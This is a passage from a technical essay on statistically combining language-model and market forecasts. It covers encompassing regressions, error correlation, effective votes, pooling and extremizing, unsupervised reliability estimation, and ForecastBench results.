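Suppose two models have unbiased errors, with a typical size (root mean squared error) of *s*₁ for the better model and *s*₂ for the weaker one. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors. If the weaker model gets weight *w*, the expected squared error of the mix is

(1 − *w*)²*s*₁² + *w*²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r* *s*₁*s*₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight:

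*w* = (*s*₁² − *r* *s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂).

The denominator is the expected squared gap between the forecasts, so it is positive unless they always agree. The weight is therefore positive only if *r* is below *s*₁/*s*₂. The table shows results for *s*₁ = 0.30 and *s*₂ = 0.36, where this threshold is 0.83. The better model's own squared error is 0.090.

| Error correlation *r* | Best weight on the weaker model | Squared error with best weight | Squared error of plain average |
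|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | 0.088 | 0.104 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the weaker model gets a weight of 0.28 and reduces the squared error from 0.090 to 0.083. At 0.75 it can still reduce the error, but a plain average of the two models is worse than the better model alone. With these two models, plain averaging helps only if the correlation is below 0.65.

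The correlation between the two models' errors equals the threshold if the weaker model has only part of the better model's information and both give the right probability for the information they have. The weaker model's error is then the better model's error plus the gap between their forecasts, and that gap is uncorrelated with the better model's error. The covariance of the two errors is therefore *s*₁², so their correlation is *s*₁/*s*₂ and the weaker model's weight is zero.

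At a correlation of 0.9, the best mix is 1.29 times the better forecast minus 0.29 times the weaker one. If the forecasts are 0.95 and 0.60, the mix is 1.05, which isn't a probability. Strictly speaking, the better forecast doesn't encompass the weaker one, because the mix has a slightly lower error. But econometricians usually test only for a positive weight on the weaker forecast, as Clements and Harvey do.

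Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models. The best and worst of them had Brier scores of 0.161 and 0.183, so the threshold for that pair is higher, at √(0.161/0.183) = 0.94. If the pair's errors were unbiased and had a correlation of 0.77, the worst model would get a weight of 0.36, and combining the two would lower the best score from 0.161 to 0.151.

### When miscalibration looks like information

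If one forecast is poorly calibrated, a useless second forecast can look informative. Suppose A gives a probability of 0.9 to half of all claims and 0.1 to the rest, but the shares that are true are 80% and 20%. B gives every claim 0.5, so it doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. When A gives 0.9, the true share is 0.1 below A's forecast and B's forecast is 0.4 below it. When A gives 0.1, both are above A's forecast by the same amounts. Regressing A's error on the gap between the two forecasts therefore gives B a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the mix is perfectly calibrated, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. The Brier score falls from 0.17 to 0.16, but only because B pulls A's overconfident forecasts towards 0.5, which the user could have done without B.

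Clements and Harvey recommend a more general regression, in which the weights need not add up to one:

outcome = α + β₁ × A's forecast + β₂ × B's forecast + noise.

In the example, an α of 0.125 and a β₁ of 0.75 correct A's overconfidence, and B's forecasts then explain nothing more. Clements and Harvey define encompassing as β₂ = 0 in this regression. Making the weights sum to one gives the simpler regression on the gap, while fixing A's weight at one gives Chong and Hendry's original test. In Clements and Harvey's calculations, all three versions agreed when the forecasters made the best use of their information. When they didn't, the two restricted versions could give B a nonzero weight even though A encompassed it. Chatbots' stated probabilities are often too high, so the general version is safer for them.

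Clements and Harvey also developed a test for the log score, in which the scorer chooses the weights that minimize the log score of the mix. In the cases they examined, encompassing held under the log score whenever it held under the Brier score. In small samples, however, the log version too often indicated that B added information when it didn't.

The regression can instead use log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), for both the forecasts and the fitted probability. This keeps every fitted probability between 0 and 1. If A is calibrated and encompasses B, the constant is 0, A's coefficient is 1 and B's is 0. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) uses a similar curve, called a probit, but leaves the forecast probabilities untransformed. A perfectly calibrated forecast doesn't fit that curve exactly, so a second forecast may appear to add information when it only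 corrects for that mismatch.

All of these regressions correct only simple forms of miscalibration. If A is overconfident at some probabilities and underconfident at others, the scorer may first have to recalibrate A's probabilities on a separate set of claims.

### When forecasts nearly coincide

The closer two forecasts are, the harder it is to estimate β. Its standard error is roughly the typical error of the mix divided by the product of the typical gap between the forecasts and the square root of the number of claims. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, the typical gap is 0.30, and the weight of 0.28 would reach 1.96 standard errors with about 45 independent claims. With a typical gap of 0.05, it would take about 1,800 claims for the same weight to reach that level.

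However, the possible reduction in squared error also shrinks, from 0.007 to 0.0002. A scorer who finds no significant β should therefore report a confidence interval for this reduction. The user can ignore B if the interval is narrow and around zero, but a wide interval means only that the test had too few claims.

### Can a language model improve on a market price?

Prediction markets offer a demanding test because a price already combines the information of many traders. Alur and colleagues regressed outcomes on the market price and the forecast from the AIA Forecaster, Bridgewater's search-based system, with non-negative weights that add up to one. They used 76 market questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, and 1,610 items from more heavily traded markets. They scored the mix on each item using weights estimated from all the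 others.

| | ForecastBench markets | Heavily traded markets |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the system (95% interval) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Weight on the price (95% interval) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |
| Brier score of the system | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Brier score of the price | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Brier score of the mix | 0.079 | 0.106 |

On the ForecastBench markets, the mix scored worse than the system alone, but the system's forecasts seem to have used the price already. Alur and colleagues report that the system scored 0.085 without the price in its prompt and 0.075 with it. The sample of 76 questions is also too small to rule out a large contribution from the price, since the interval for its weight reaches 0.58.

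The heavily traded markets are a better example of a weaker forecast adding information. The system was less accurate than the price, although the difference fell just short of the usual significance threshold in a paired test (*p* = 0.057), and the mix of the two was more accurate than either alone.

The evidence for this gain is weaker than the intervals suggest. The 1,610 items cover only 322 markets, with five forecast dates for each, and all five share one outcome. If the researchers resampled single items instead of whole markets, the intervals are too narrow, by a factor of up to about 2.2. The lower limit for the system's weight could then be close to zero. Because the weights add up to one, the regression may also reward the system for correcting a miscalibrated price. (The two intervals should mirror each other, but 0.12 and 0.80 don't add up to one, so one of these limits is probably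 a misprint.)

### Market prices on ForecastBench

ForecastBench gives its forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous author Dominus (2026) compared 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, with the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

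Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that the forecasters saw, but the benchmark's adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so the test is somewhat harsh on forecasters who couldn't look up the newer price. Dominus also estimated the score for simply copying the older price, and found that 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better. That count is not adjusted for chance.

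Models forecast much better when they are shown the market price, but they still score below the price itself. The Forecasting Research Institute runs some models on the same questions with and without the price. On the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50, the median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

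Two forecasters came close to beating the market. The AI system Cassi had a Brier score 0.022 lower than the newer price, and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, was 0.017 lower. Their *p*-values were 0.004 and 0.017 before correction. Dominus argues that neither needs correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark's designers chose as a comparison group in advance, but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because of its good score, presumably on many of the same questions.

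Dominus's test compares accuracy, so it can't show whether a forecaster less accurate than the market price still adds information to it. Vaticinus Research (*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, 2026) tested this with a log-odds regression on 370,972 model forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The group, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much each model's forecasts improved the average log score of a regression that already included the price.

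Even a useless forecast tends to improve the fit to the data used in the regression. With *n* questions, the average improvement is about 1/(2*n*), or 0.01 for 50 questions. The models' average improvement was 0.0046 before subtracting this amount and 0.0012 afterwards. Newer models did no better than older ones, and the corrected average for models released in 2026 was slightly negative. A true improvement can't be negative, because the regression can always give the forecast zero weight, so the negative average probably reflects noise or an overcorrection.

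The corrected figure for superforecasters was about 0.09, based on the one 2024 round with published human forecasts. The 23 superforecasters answered about 28 market questions each, and the correction is only approximate in samples this small. On the same 56 questions, their advantage over the models was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. The superforecasters therefore seem to have added more than the models did, but how much more is very uncertain.

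The low average for models includes many older models and simple prompts, so some AI systems may still add information. Systems from outside teams, some of which searched the web, averaged 0.0040, but this advantage disappeared when Vaticinus Research left out their best round. The data also aren't enough to identify which individual models add the most. When the researchers split the questions into random halves, rankings by regression coefficient correlated at only 0.22 between the halves, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

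They also tried to check whether forecasters were only correcting biases in the price. Recalibrating the price on so few questions added so much noise that models with almost no new information appeared to improve the log score by 0.05. Recalibration therefore guards against false findings of new information only if the scorer has enough data.

### Have AI systems matched superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi ranked above them on market questions. Tests of equal accuracy gave *p*-values of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but they do not show that the true difference is small. The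 Institute acknowledged that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and warned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply *Not So Fast* that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. In its experience, discussion and updating are essential to good forecasts. The company also points out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. This shows that a model can score well by staying close to the price, but it doesn't show that Cassi did.

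Changes in the published index can also mislead. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6. Dominus shows that their forecasts and their score relative to the market hadn't changed, and that the index fell because the Institute rescales it as the pool of questions changes.

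Dominus's result doesn't contradict the Institute's, because Cassi could match the superforecasters without either clearly beating the market. Equal accuracy also wouldn't show that Cassi's forecasts add nothing to the superforecasters'. An encompassing test could check this, but it would require both to forecast the same questions, and the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions all date from July 2024, before Cassi's entry in 2026. The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026, which could supply shared questions.

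In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) stated that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans, citing the Institute's post without its caveats. A comparison with recent human forecasts better supports rough parity. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

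### A test for settled claims

No one appears to have published a formal encompassing test between two different language models on settled factual claims. The closest study, *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026), tested whether a more compressed copy of a small model helps detect the original's wrong answers. It measured how often a wrong multiple-choice answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Adding the copy's disagreement to the model's own confidence raised this figure by 0.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.5). For a somewhat larger model, the gain was 0.3 points and the interval included zero.

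Asking the original model again with the answer options in a different order worked better. Disagreement between the two passes identified the wrong answer 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the model's uncertainty on the first pass. Some of the benefit of a second opinion can therefore come from asking the same model twice. Both copies in the compression experiment came from the same trained weights, so a different model might add more.

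Other studies provide parts of the test. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) estimates what each of several confidence measures adds to the others in predicting whether an answer is correct, but all the measures come from one model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model and treats a low probability from that model for the first model's answer as a sign of error. After calibration, that probability could serve as B's forecast in an encompassing regression.

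To run the full test, a scorer would have both models rate the same random sample of claims from A's answers in real use, without access to each other's ratings. People would label the claims, because a model grader that shared B's mistakes would make B appear to add information.

The scorer would recalibrate A on one part of the sample, then regress the remaining labels on both models' log-odds, with standard errors clustered by answer or topic. Stated probabilities of 0% and 100% would need a cap, since their log-odds are infinite. The scorer would also measure how much adding B reduces the loss on claims not used to estimate the weights.

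A second run of A with a reworded prompt would serve as a control. If it improved A's forecasts as much as B did, the user would have no reason to pay for a different model.

The number of claims needed depends on how much B helps. If B could lower A's Brier score from 0.080 to 0.078, we would need about 310 independent claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With the design effect of 2.8 from the earlier clustered example, this rises to about 870. An improvement a quarter as large would take about four times as many.

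## How should the answers of several models be weighted?

If the weights must sum to one, a user with two models has one weight to choose, and the best choice depends on the models' accuracy and the correlation between their errors. With ten models, the user must choose nine weights and soon lacks enough data to choose them well. Equal weights need no data and are surprisingly hard to improve on.

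### The floor set by correlation

Suppose *k* models make unbiased forecasts, each with an expected squared error of *s*², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r*. The error of the average forecast is the sum of the *k* errors divided by *k*. Squaring that sum gives *k* squared errors, each *s*² on average, and *k*(*k* − 1) products of two different errors, each *r s*² on average. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

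[*k s*² + *k*(*k* − 1) *r s*²] / *k*² = *s*² (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*).

Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the error never falls below *r s*². The table shows the effect for models with a squared error of 0.100.

| Number of models | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.087 |
| 9 | 0.011 | 0.047 | 0.082 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.040 | 0.080 |

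Part of this floor is the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which no choice of weights can remove. *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) separates this unpredictability from each forecaster's own departure from the best possible forecast.

Yes-or-no answers have a similar floor. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each model a hidden score for each question, made up of a component common to all the models and some noise of its own. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold. In a very large panel the separate noise cancels out, but the panel is still wrong whenever the common component is bad enough to make most models err. If each model errs with probability ε and the hidden scores have a correlation of ρ, even the best possible voting rule errs with probability

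Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.29, an unlimited number of models would still be wrong on 12% of questions.

### Effective votes

The same formula shows how many independent models a correlated panel is worth. The average of *n* independent models has a squared error of *s*²/*n*. Setting this equal to the panel's error and solving for *n* gives the number of *effective votes*:

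*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The denominator is the design effect from the clustered test sets, applied to models instead of claims. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) used the formula on nine models from seven developers. The models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation cannot raise the total above 1/*r*, or about 2.6, and five models already provide nearly 2.

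Effective votes measure how much averaging reduces the noise in a panel's errors, not how often its majority is right. In an invented example, three models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and each pair is wrong together on 8. The error correlation between any two models is 0.25, which gives the panel 2 effective votes.

| Number of questions | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 56 | 64 |
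| One model wrong | 36 | 12 |
| Two models wrong | 0 | 24 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 0 |
| **Majority wrong** | **8** | **24** |

The majority does much better than a single model in the first case and worse in the second, but the share of votes, treated as a probability, has a Brier score of 0.12 in both.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn against using the number of effective votes to predict accuracy. Three leading models from different developers, asked to pick the better of two responses, had an error correlation of 0.56 and only 1.41 effective votes. A mixed panel of eleven models, five of them small open ones, had 3.83. But the majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the eleven. The formula for effective votes assumes that the models are equally good, and the larger panel's extra independence came from much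 weaker ones.

### Why an average beats the average member

Even when the user knows nothing about the correlations, averaging comes with one guarantee. For forecasts *p*₁ to *p*ₖ with average *p̄*, and an outcome *y*,

(*p̄* − *y*)² = mean of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² − mean of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The last term is the *spread* of the forecasts around their average. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) attribute this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) and note that later work extended it to other losses, including the log score.

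Suppose three models give a true claim probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.22. The spread of the forecasts, measured as their mean squared distance from the average, is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. The average forecast therefore has a squared error of 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16.

Because the spread can't be negative, the average's squared error on a claim is never higher than the members' mean squared error, and it is lower whenever the models disagree. But the average can still do worse than a single member, such as the first model, whose squared error was only 0.01. The average beats the best model over a whole test set only if the spread exceeds the gap between the members' mean loss and the best model's loss. Adding a model that guesses at random would increase the spread, but it would usually increase the mean loss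 by more.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have repeatedly found that weights estimated from past errors do no better than equal weights, and often do worse. This is called the forecast combination puzzle, a name that *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces to Stock and Watson in 2004. It is a puzzle because, in theory, a better model should get more weight. When the errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are proportional to 1/*s*², and a similar formula takes account of correlations.

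The usual explanation is that the formula requires the true variances and correlations, and the forecaster has only estimates. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported this with simulations and a new look at one of Stock and Watson's studies. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, supplied the theory. For two forecasts and a weight estimated from separate data, the variance of the combined error is what a fixed weight would give, plus

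(variance of the weight) × (variance of the gap between the forecasts).

Equal weights are fixed, so they avoid the extra variance that comes from estimating weights. If the forecaster estimates the weights from the same data as the forecasts, the combination can also be biased even when each forecast is unbiased. Claeskens and colleagues conclude that the supposedly optimal combination may do worse than equal weights, or even than one of the original forecasts.

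Estimation error explains the puzzle only if the best weights would have improved little on equal weights. Elliott and Liao show why the possible improvement is often small. In a long-running survey of US professional forecasters, people who predicted economic growth had similar error variances and highly correlated errors. Elliott and Liao estimated weights for 6,648 groups of three forecasters, and equal weights did better in about half of the groups on data not used for the estimates. They also show that, when forecasters have equal error variances and no negative correlations between their errors, the gain from the best weights is largest when those weights drop some forecasters and average the rest. A user could therefore get much of the benefit by choosing which models to keep and averaging their answers.

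Another explanation is that weights estimated from old data can be wrong if the forecasters have since changed, which is a risk with hosted language models that their developers update. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual tests often lack the power to detect a real advantage for estimated weights, so equal weights are preferred by default. It finds that more efficient estimation avoids the problem where it is feasible.

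### How many scored claims do learned weights need?

Elliott and Liao's formula gives a simple break-even rule. In the conditions most favourable to regression, learning the weights of *k* models from *n* independent claims raises the expected squared error to

(error with the best weights) × (1 + (*k* − 1)/*n*).

If the error with equal weights exceeds the error with the best weights by a fraction *g*, learned weights have a lower error than equal weights only when *n* is greater than (*k* − 1)/*g*.

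Suppose five models have squared errors of 0.090, 0.095, 0.100, 0.105 and 0.110, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.7. The best weights are 34%, 26%, 19%, 13% and 7%. They give a squared error of 0.0745, while equal weights give 0.0759. Because the gain is only 1.9%, estimated weights need about 215 claims to break even with equal weights.

| Claims used to learn the weights | Expected squared error, learned weights | Equal weights |
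|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0805 | 0.0759 |
| 100 | 0.0775 | 0.0759 |
| 215 | 0.0759 | 0.0759 |
| 1,000 | 0.0748 | 0.0759 |

With the design effect of 2.8 from the earlier clustered example, break-even would take about 600 claims. With fifteen models and a possible gain of 1%, it would take 1,400 independent claims. But it would take only 19 for the pair from the encompassing example, which had typical errors of 0.30 and 0.36 and a correlation of 0.6. That number is smaller because there is one weight to learn and the gain is about 5%.

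Smith and Wallis's evidence supports the compromise of ignoring the correlations and weighting each model by the inverse of its squared error. For the five models, this gives weights between 18% and 22% and a squared error of 0.0755. These weights achieve about a quarter of the possible gain and are much easier to estimate.

Language models can supply far more scored forecasts than a quarterly economic survey. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined pairs of models on ForecastBench and learned each pair's weights from at least 500 resolved questions. The learned weights usually did better than equal ones, as the break-even rule would suggest. Because the learned weights don't have to add up to one, some of the gain may come from rescaling the forecasts, although the researchers report that recalibrating single models doesn't generally explain it.

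### Linear and log-odds pools

So far, averaging has meant a *linear pool*, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities. A *log-odds pool* averages the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and converts the result back to a probability.

Suppose one model gives a claim a probability of 0.60 and another gives it 0.99. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.795. The log-odds are 0.41 and 4.60, which average 2.50, so the log-odds pool gives 0.924. If the claim is true, the squared error is 0.042 for the linear pool and 0.006 for the log-odds pool. If it is false, the errors are 0.63 and 0.85. The log-odds pool has the lower expected Brier score if the true probability is above 0.86, the midpoint between the two pooled probabilities.

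The log-odds pool gives a very confident model more influence, which helps only if its confidence is justified. A single forecast of exactly 0 or 1 overrides all the others unless the scorer caps it.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

When two calibrated models with different evidence both give a claim a probability of 0.8, the average of their answers may be too low. Suppose half of all claims are true, and each model has a clue that is right 80% of the time. Each model is perfectly calibrated if it gives 0.8 when its clue indicates "true" and 0.2 otherwise. If the clues err independently, both indicate "true" for 64% of true claims and 4% of false ones. A claim that both models put at 0.8 is therefore true with probability 0.64/0.68 = 0.94, but the average is 0.8.

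Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that this is a general property of linear pools. The reason is short. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. The average's covariance with the outcome is therefore the mean of the members' variances, which equals the variance of the average plus the expected spread. A regression of outcomes on the average then has a slope of

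1 + spread / variance of the average.

The slope is above 1 if the forecasts ever differ, so outcomes vary more than the average forecast implies. In the example, the slope is 1 + 0.0288/0.0612 = 1.47.

The remedy is to push the pooled forecast towards 0 or 1, which is known as *extremizing*. A common method multiplies the log-odds by a factor above 1. If the two models have independent clues, the right factor is 2, which turns 0.8 into 0.94. If they have the same clue, their agreement adds no information, and the forecast should stay at 0.8. The table shows the cases in between, where *r* is the correlation between the clues' errors.

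| Error correlation | Share true when both say 0.8 | Right factor | Brier score of average | Brier score with factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.131 | 0.118 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.3 | 0.146 | 0.149 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.1 | 0.154 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.160 | 0.180 |

Doubling the log-odds is already slightly harmful at a correlation of 0.5. Peng and colleagues cite 2016 work by Satopää and others that also ties the right amount of extremizing to how much the forecasters' information differs. Language models share so much information that a factor suited to a crowd of people is probably too large for them. Chatbots also tend to start out overconfident, and averaging can offset some of that. A user should therefore estimate the factor from scored claims, and it may be below 1.

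### Votes weighted by log-odds

When models give answers without probabilities, the user has to combine votes. Suppose model *i* is right with probability π*ᵢ* whether a claim is true or false, the models' errors are independent, and the claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone votes. By Bayes' rule, each vote for "true" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by π*ᵢ*/(1 − π*ᵢ*), and each vote for "false" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, in which each model has a weight of

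ln(π*ᵢ* / (1 − π*ᵢ*)).

A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The first model therefore outweighs five of the second kind, but not six.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when a question has more than two possible answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) derives the weight ln(π*ᵢ* *m* / (1 − π*ᵢ*)) for a question with *m* equally tempting wrong options. On a four-option question, *m* is 3 and the two weights become 3.30 and 1.50. Three of the weaker models can now outvote the stronger one if they choose the same answer, because independent mistakes would rarely coincide. A model that does worse than random guessing gets a negative weight.

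The formula assumes that the models' errors are independent. If three models are each right 80% of the time and all answer "true", it gives odds of 4³ = 64 to 1, or a 98.5% probability that the claim is true. If the three always give the same answer, the right figure is 80%. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that a weighted vote can still be the best rule when models depend on each other in the same way for true and false claims, provided the weights account for that dependence. If the dependence differs between true and false claims, even the best weighted vote may be inadequate. In an extreme case they construct, each model votes "true" half the time regardless of the claim, but the models tend to vote alike on one type of claim and not on the other. A single vote then carries no information,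 but with many models, the size of the majority for either answer shows almost perfectly whether the claim is true.

### Estimating reliability without labels

Calculating the weights requires each model's accuracy, and measuring accuracy normally requires labelled claims. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating accuracy from the answers alone. Its simplest version, which gives each model a single reliability, works as follows.

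1. Give every model the same starting reliability, such as 0.7.
2. For each question, use the log-odds vote to calculate the probability that each answer is right.
3. Set each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Weighting models by how often they agree with each other is sensible if their errors are independent. Accurate models then agree more often than inaccurate ones, because there are more ways to be wrong than right or because their errors fall on different questions. On yes-or-no questions, however, a set of models that is usually wrong can show the same pattern of agreement as a set that is usually right, so the user has to assume that most of the models do better than chance.

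Step 3 is the weak point because it scores a model by its agreement with the inferred answer, which the models determine. Suppose model A is right on 90% of yes-or-no claims, while B and C always give the same answer as each other and are right on 70%. A's errors are independent of theirs. All three agree on 66% of claims, and A disagrees with B and C on the other 34%.

| Estimated reliability | A | B and C |
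|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After one round | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| After two rounds | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Final | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| **True accuracy** | **0.90** | **0.70** |

In the first round, B and C outvote A whenever A disagrees with them, so their estimated reliability rises. This gives them more weight in the next round, which lowers A's estimated reliability. The method ends up treating B and C as infallible and is right on 70% of claims, whereas A alone would have been right on 90%. More unlabelled claims wouldn't help, because the pattern of agreement would stay the same.

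Real models are rarely exact copies, and the results are mixed. In Kohli's tests with nine models, the method scored 70.7% against 72.0% for a simple majority on one dataset, 89.5% against 88.7% on another, and about the same as the majority on two more. Rozza and colleagues had better results with nine small models on 1,560 questions. They used eight answers from each model where possible and adapted the method to use how often each answer came up. Their combination was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 71.4% for equal weights and 76.2% for weights learned from labels. The models did share errors, but their accuracy ranged from 24% to 75%, so even rough estimates of reliability helped. Kohli's models were much closer in accuracy, which left less to gain from weighting.

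Rozza and colleagues also found that the combination's average confidence in its chosen answers was 99.1%, far above its accuracy, as expected from a formula that counts shared evidence several times. When they used one answer per model and started with a reliability of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the procedure reached a solution that fitted the answers better but was right less than 10% of the time. A good fit to the models' answers therefore doesn't prove that the weights are right.

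More elaborate methods allow for some correlation. *AGORA* (2026) describes one for combining model graders. It needs far fewer items than Dawid and Skene's method to reach the same accuracy, but its weights still reflect any bias that all the graders share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose the voting rule. When they applied their selection procedure to eight sets of factual claims, with 100 labelled examples for each, it chose a simple majority vote every time.

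## Do combined models predict future events better?

Much of the evidence on combining language models comes from forecasts of future events. Douven describes an early, often-cited study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024), which took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament. The median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people.

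With only 31 questions, the study could not show that the two crowds were equally accurate. If the difference in squared error had a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the 95% interval for the average difference would extend about 0.05 in each direction, roughly half the Brier score of a good forecaster. The people were also volunteers forecasting at a single point in time, which Douven considers an easier benchmark to match than a prediction market, where traders keep reacting to news and to each other. A tie between the crowds also doesn't show how much either gained from pooling its forecasts, which requires comparing a combined forecast with the individual forecasts in it.

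### Repeated runs of one model

A model may forecast 60% on one run and 70% on the next because its word choices and search results vary by chance. The average of many runs converges on the model's typical forecast for the question, but more runs won't correct that forecast if it is wrong.

Alur and colleagues ran their AIA Forecaster ten times on each of 498 ForecastBench questions and compared several ways of producing a final forecast.

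| Final forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten runs | 0.1191 |
| A model weighs the ten runs without searching | 0.1168 |
| A model searches to settle disagreements between the runs | 0.1125 |
| Recalibrated mean of ten runs | 0.1076 |

The first two rows are enough to estimate how much of the error is noise. If the typical forecast has a squared error of *c* and the runs vary around it with variance *v*, one run has an expected score of *c* + *v*, and the mean of *k* runs has *c* + *v*/*k*. With scores of 0.1182 for one run and 0.1140 for the mean of ten, *v* is about 0.0047 and *c* about 0.1135. Single runs deviated from the typical forecast by about 7 percentage points. Averaging ten runs removed 90% of this noise, and averaging an unlimited number would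 lower the score by only another 0.0005. On the 1,610 items from heavily traded markets, the score also fell sharply up to five runs and only slightly after that.

In another comparison, Alur and colleagues give the score of a single run as 0.1199. By the same estimates, the scores of two random selections of one run per question would typically differ by about 0.003, so the discrepancy is unsurprising. On a benchmark with one run per question, a model can therefore easily appear better than another just because its runs were lucky.

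The searching model in the table, which Alur and colleagues call a supervisor, reads the reasoning from all ten runs and lists where they disagree. It then searches for evidence on those points, such as how often similar events have happened, and outputs a new forecast and a confidence level for the change. The system uses the new forecast if that confidence is high and otherwise keeps the mean. This lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1125.

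A supervisor that only reread the ten runs did worse than the mean. According to Alur and colleagues, language models in this role give too much weight to outlying opinions. The searches may explain why the other supervisor did better, but it also defaulted to the mean when its confidence was low, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching. The gain of 0.0015 is also small, and the comparison has no confidence intervals.

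### Adding a different model

A different model can correct errors that all runs of the first model share. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b further trained on forecasting questions. The researchers allowed at most three forecasts from any one model and scored all 101 possible allocations on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on Metaculus.

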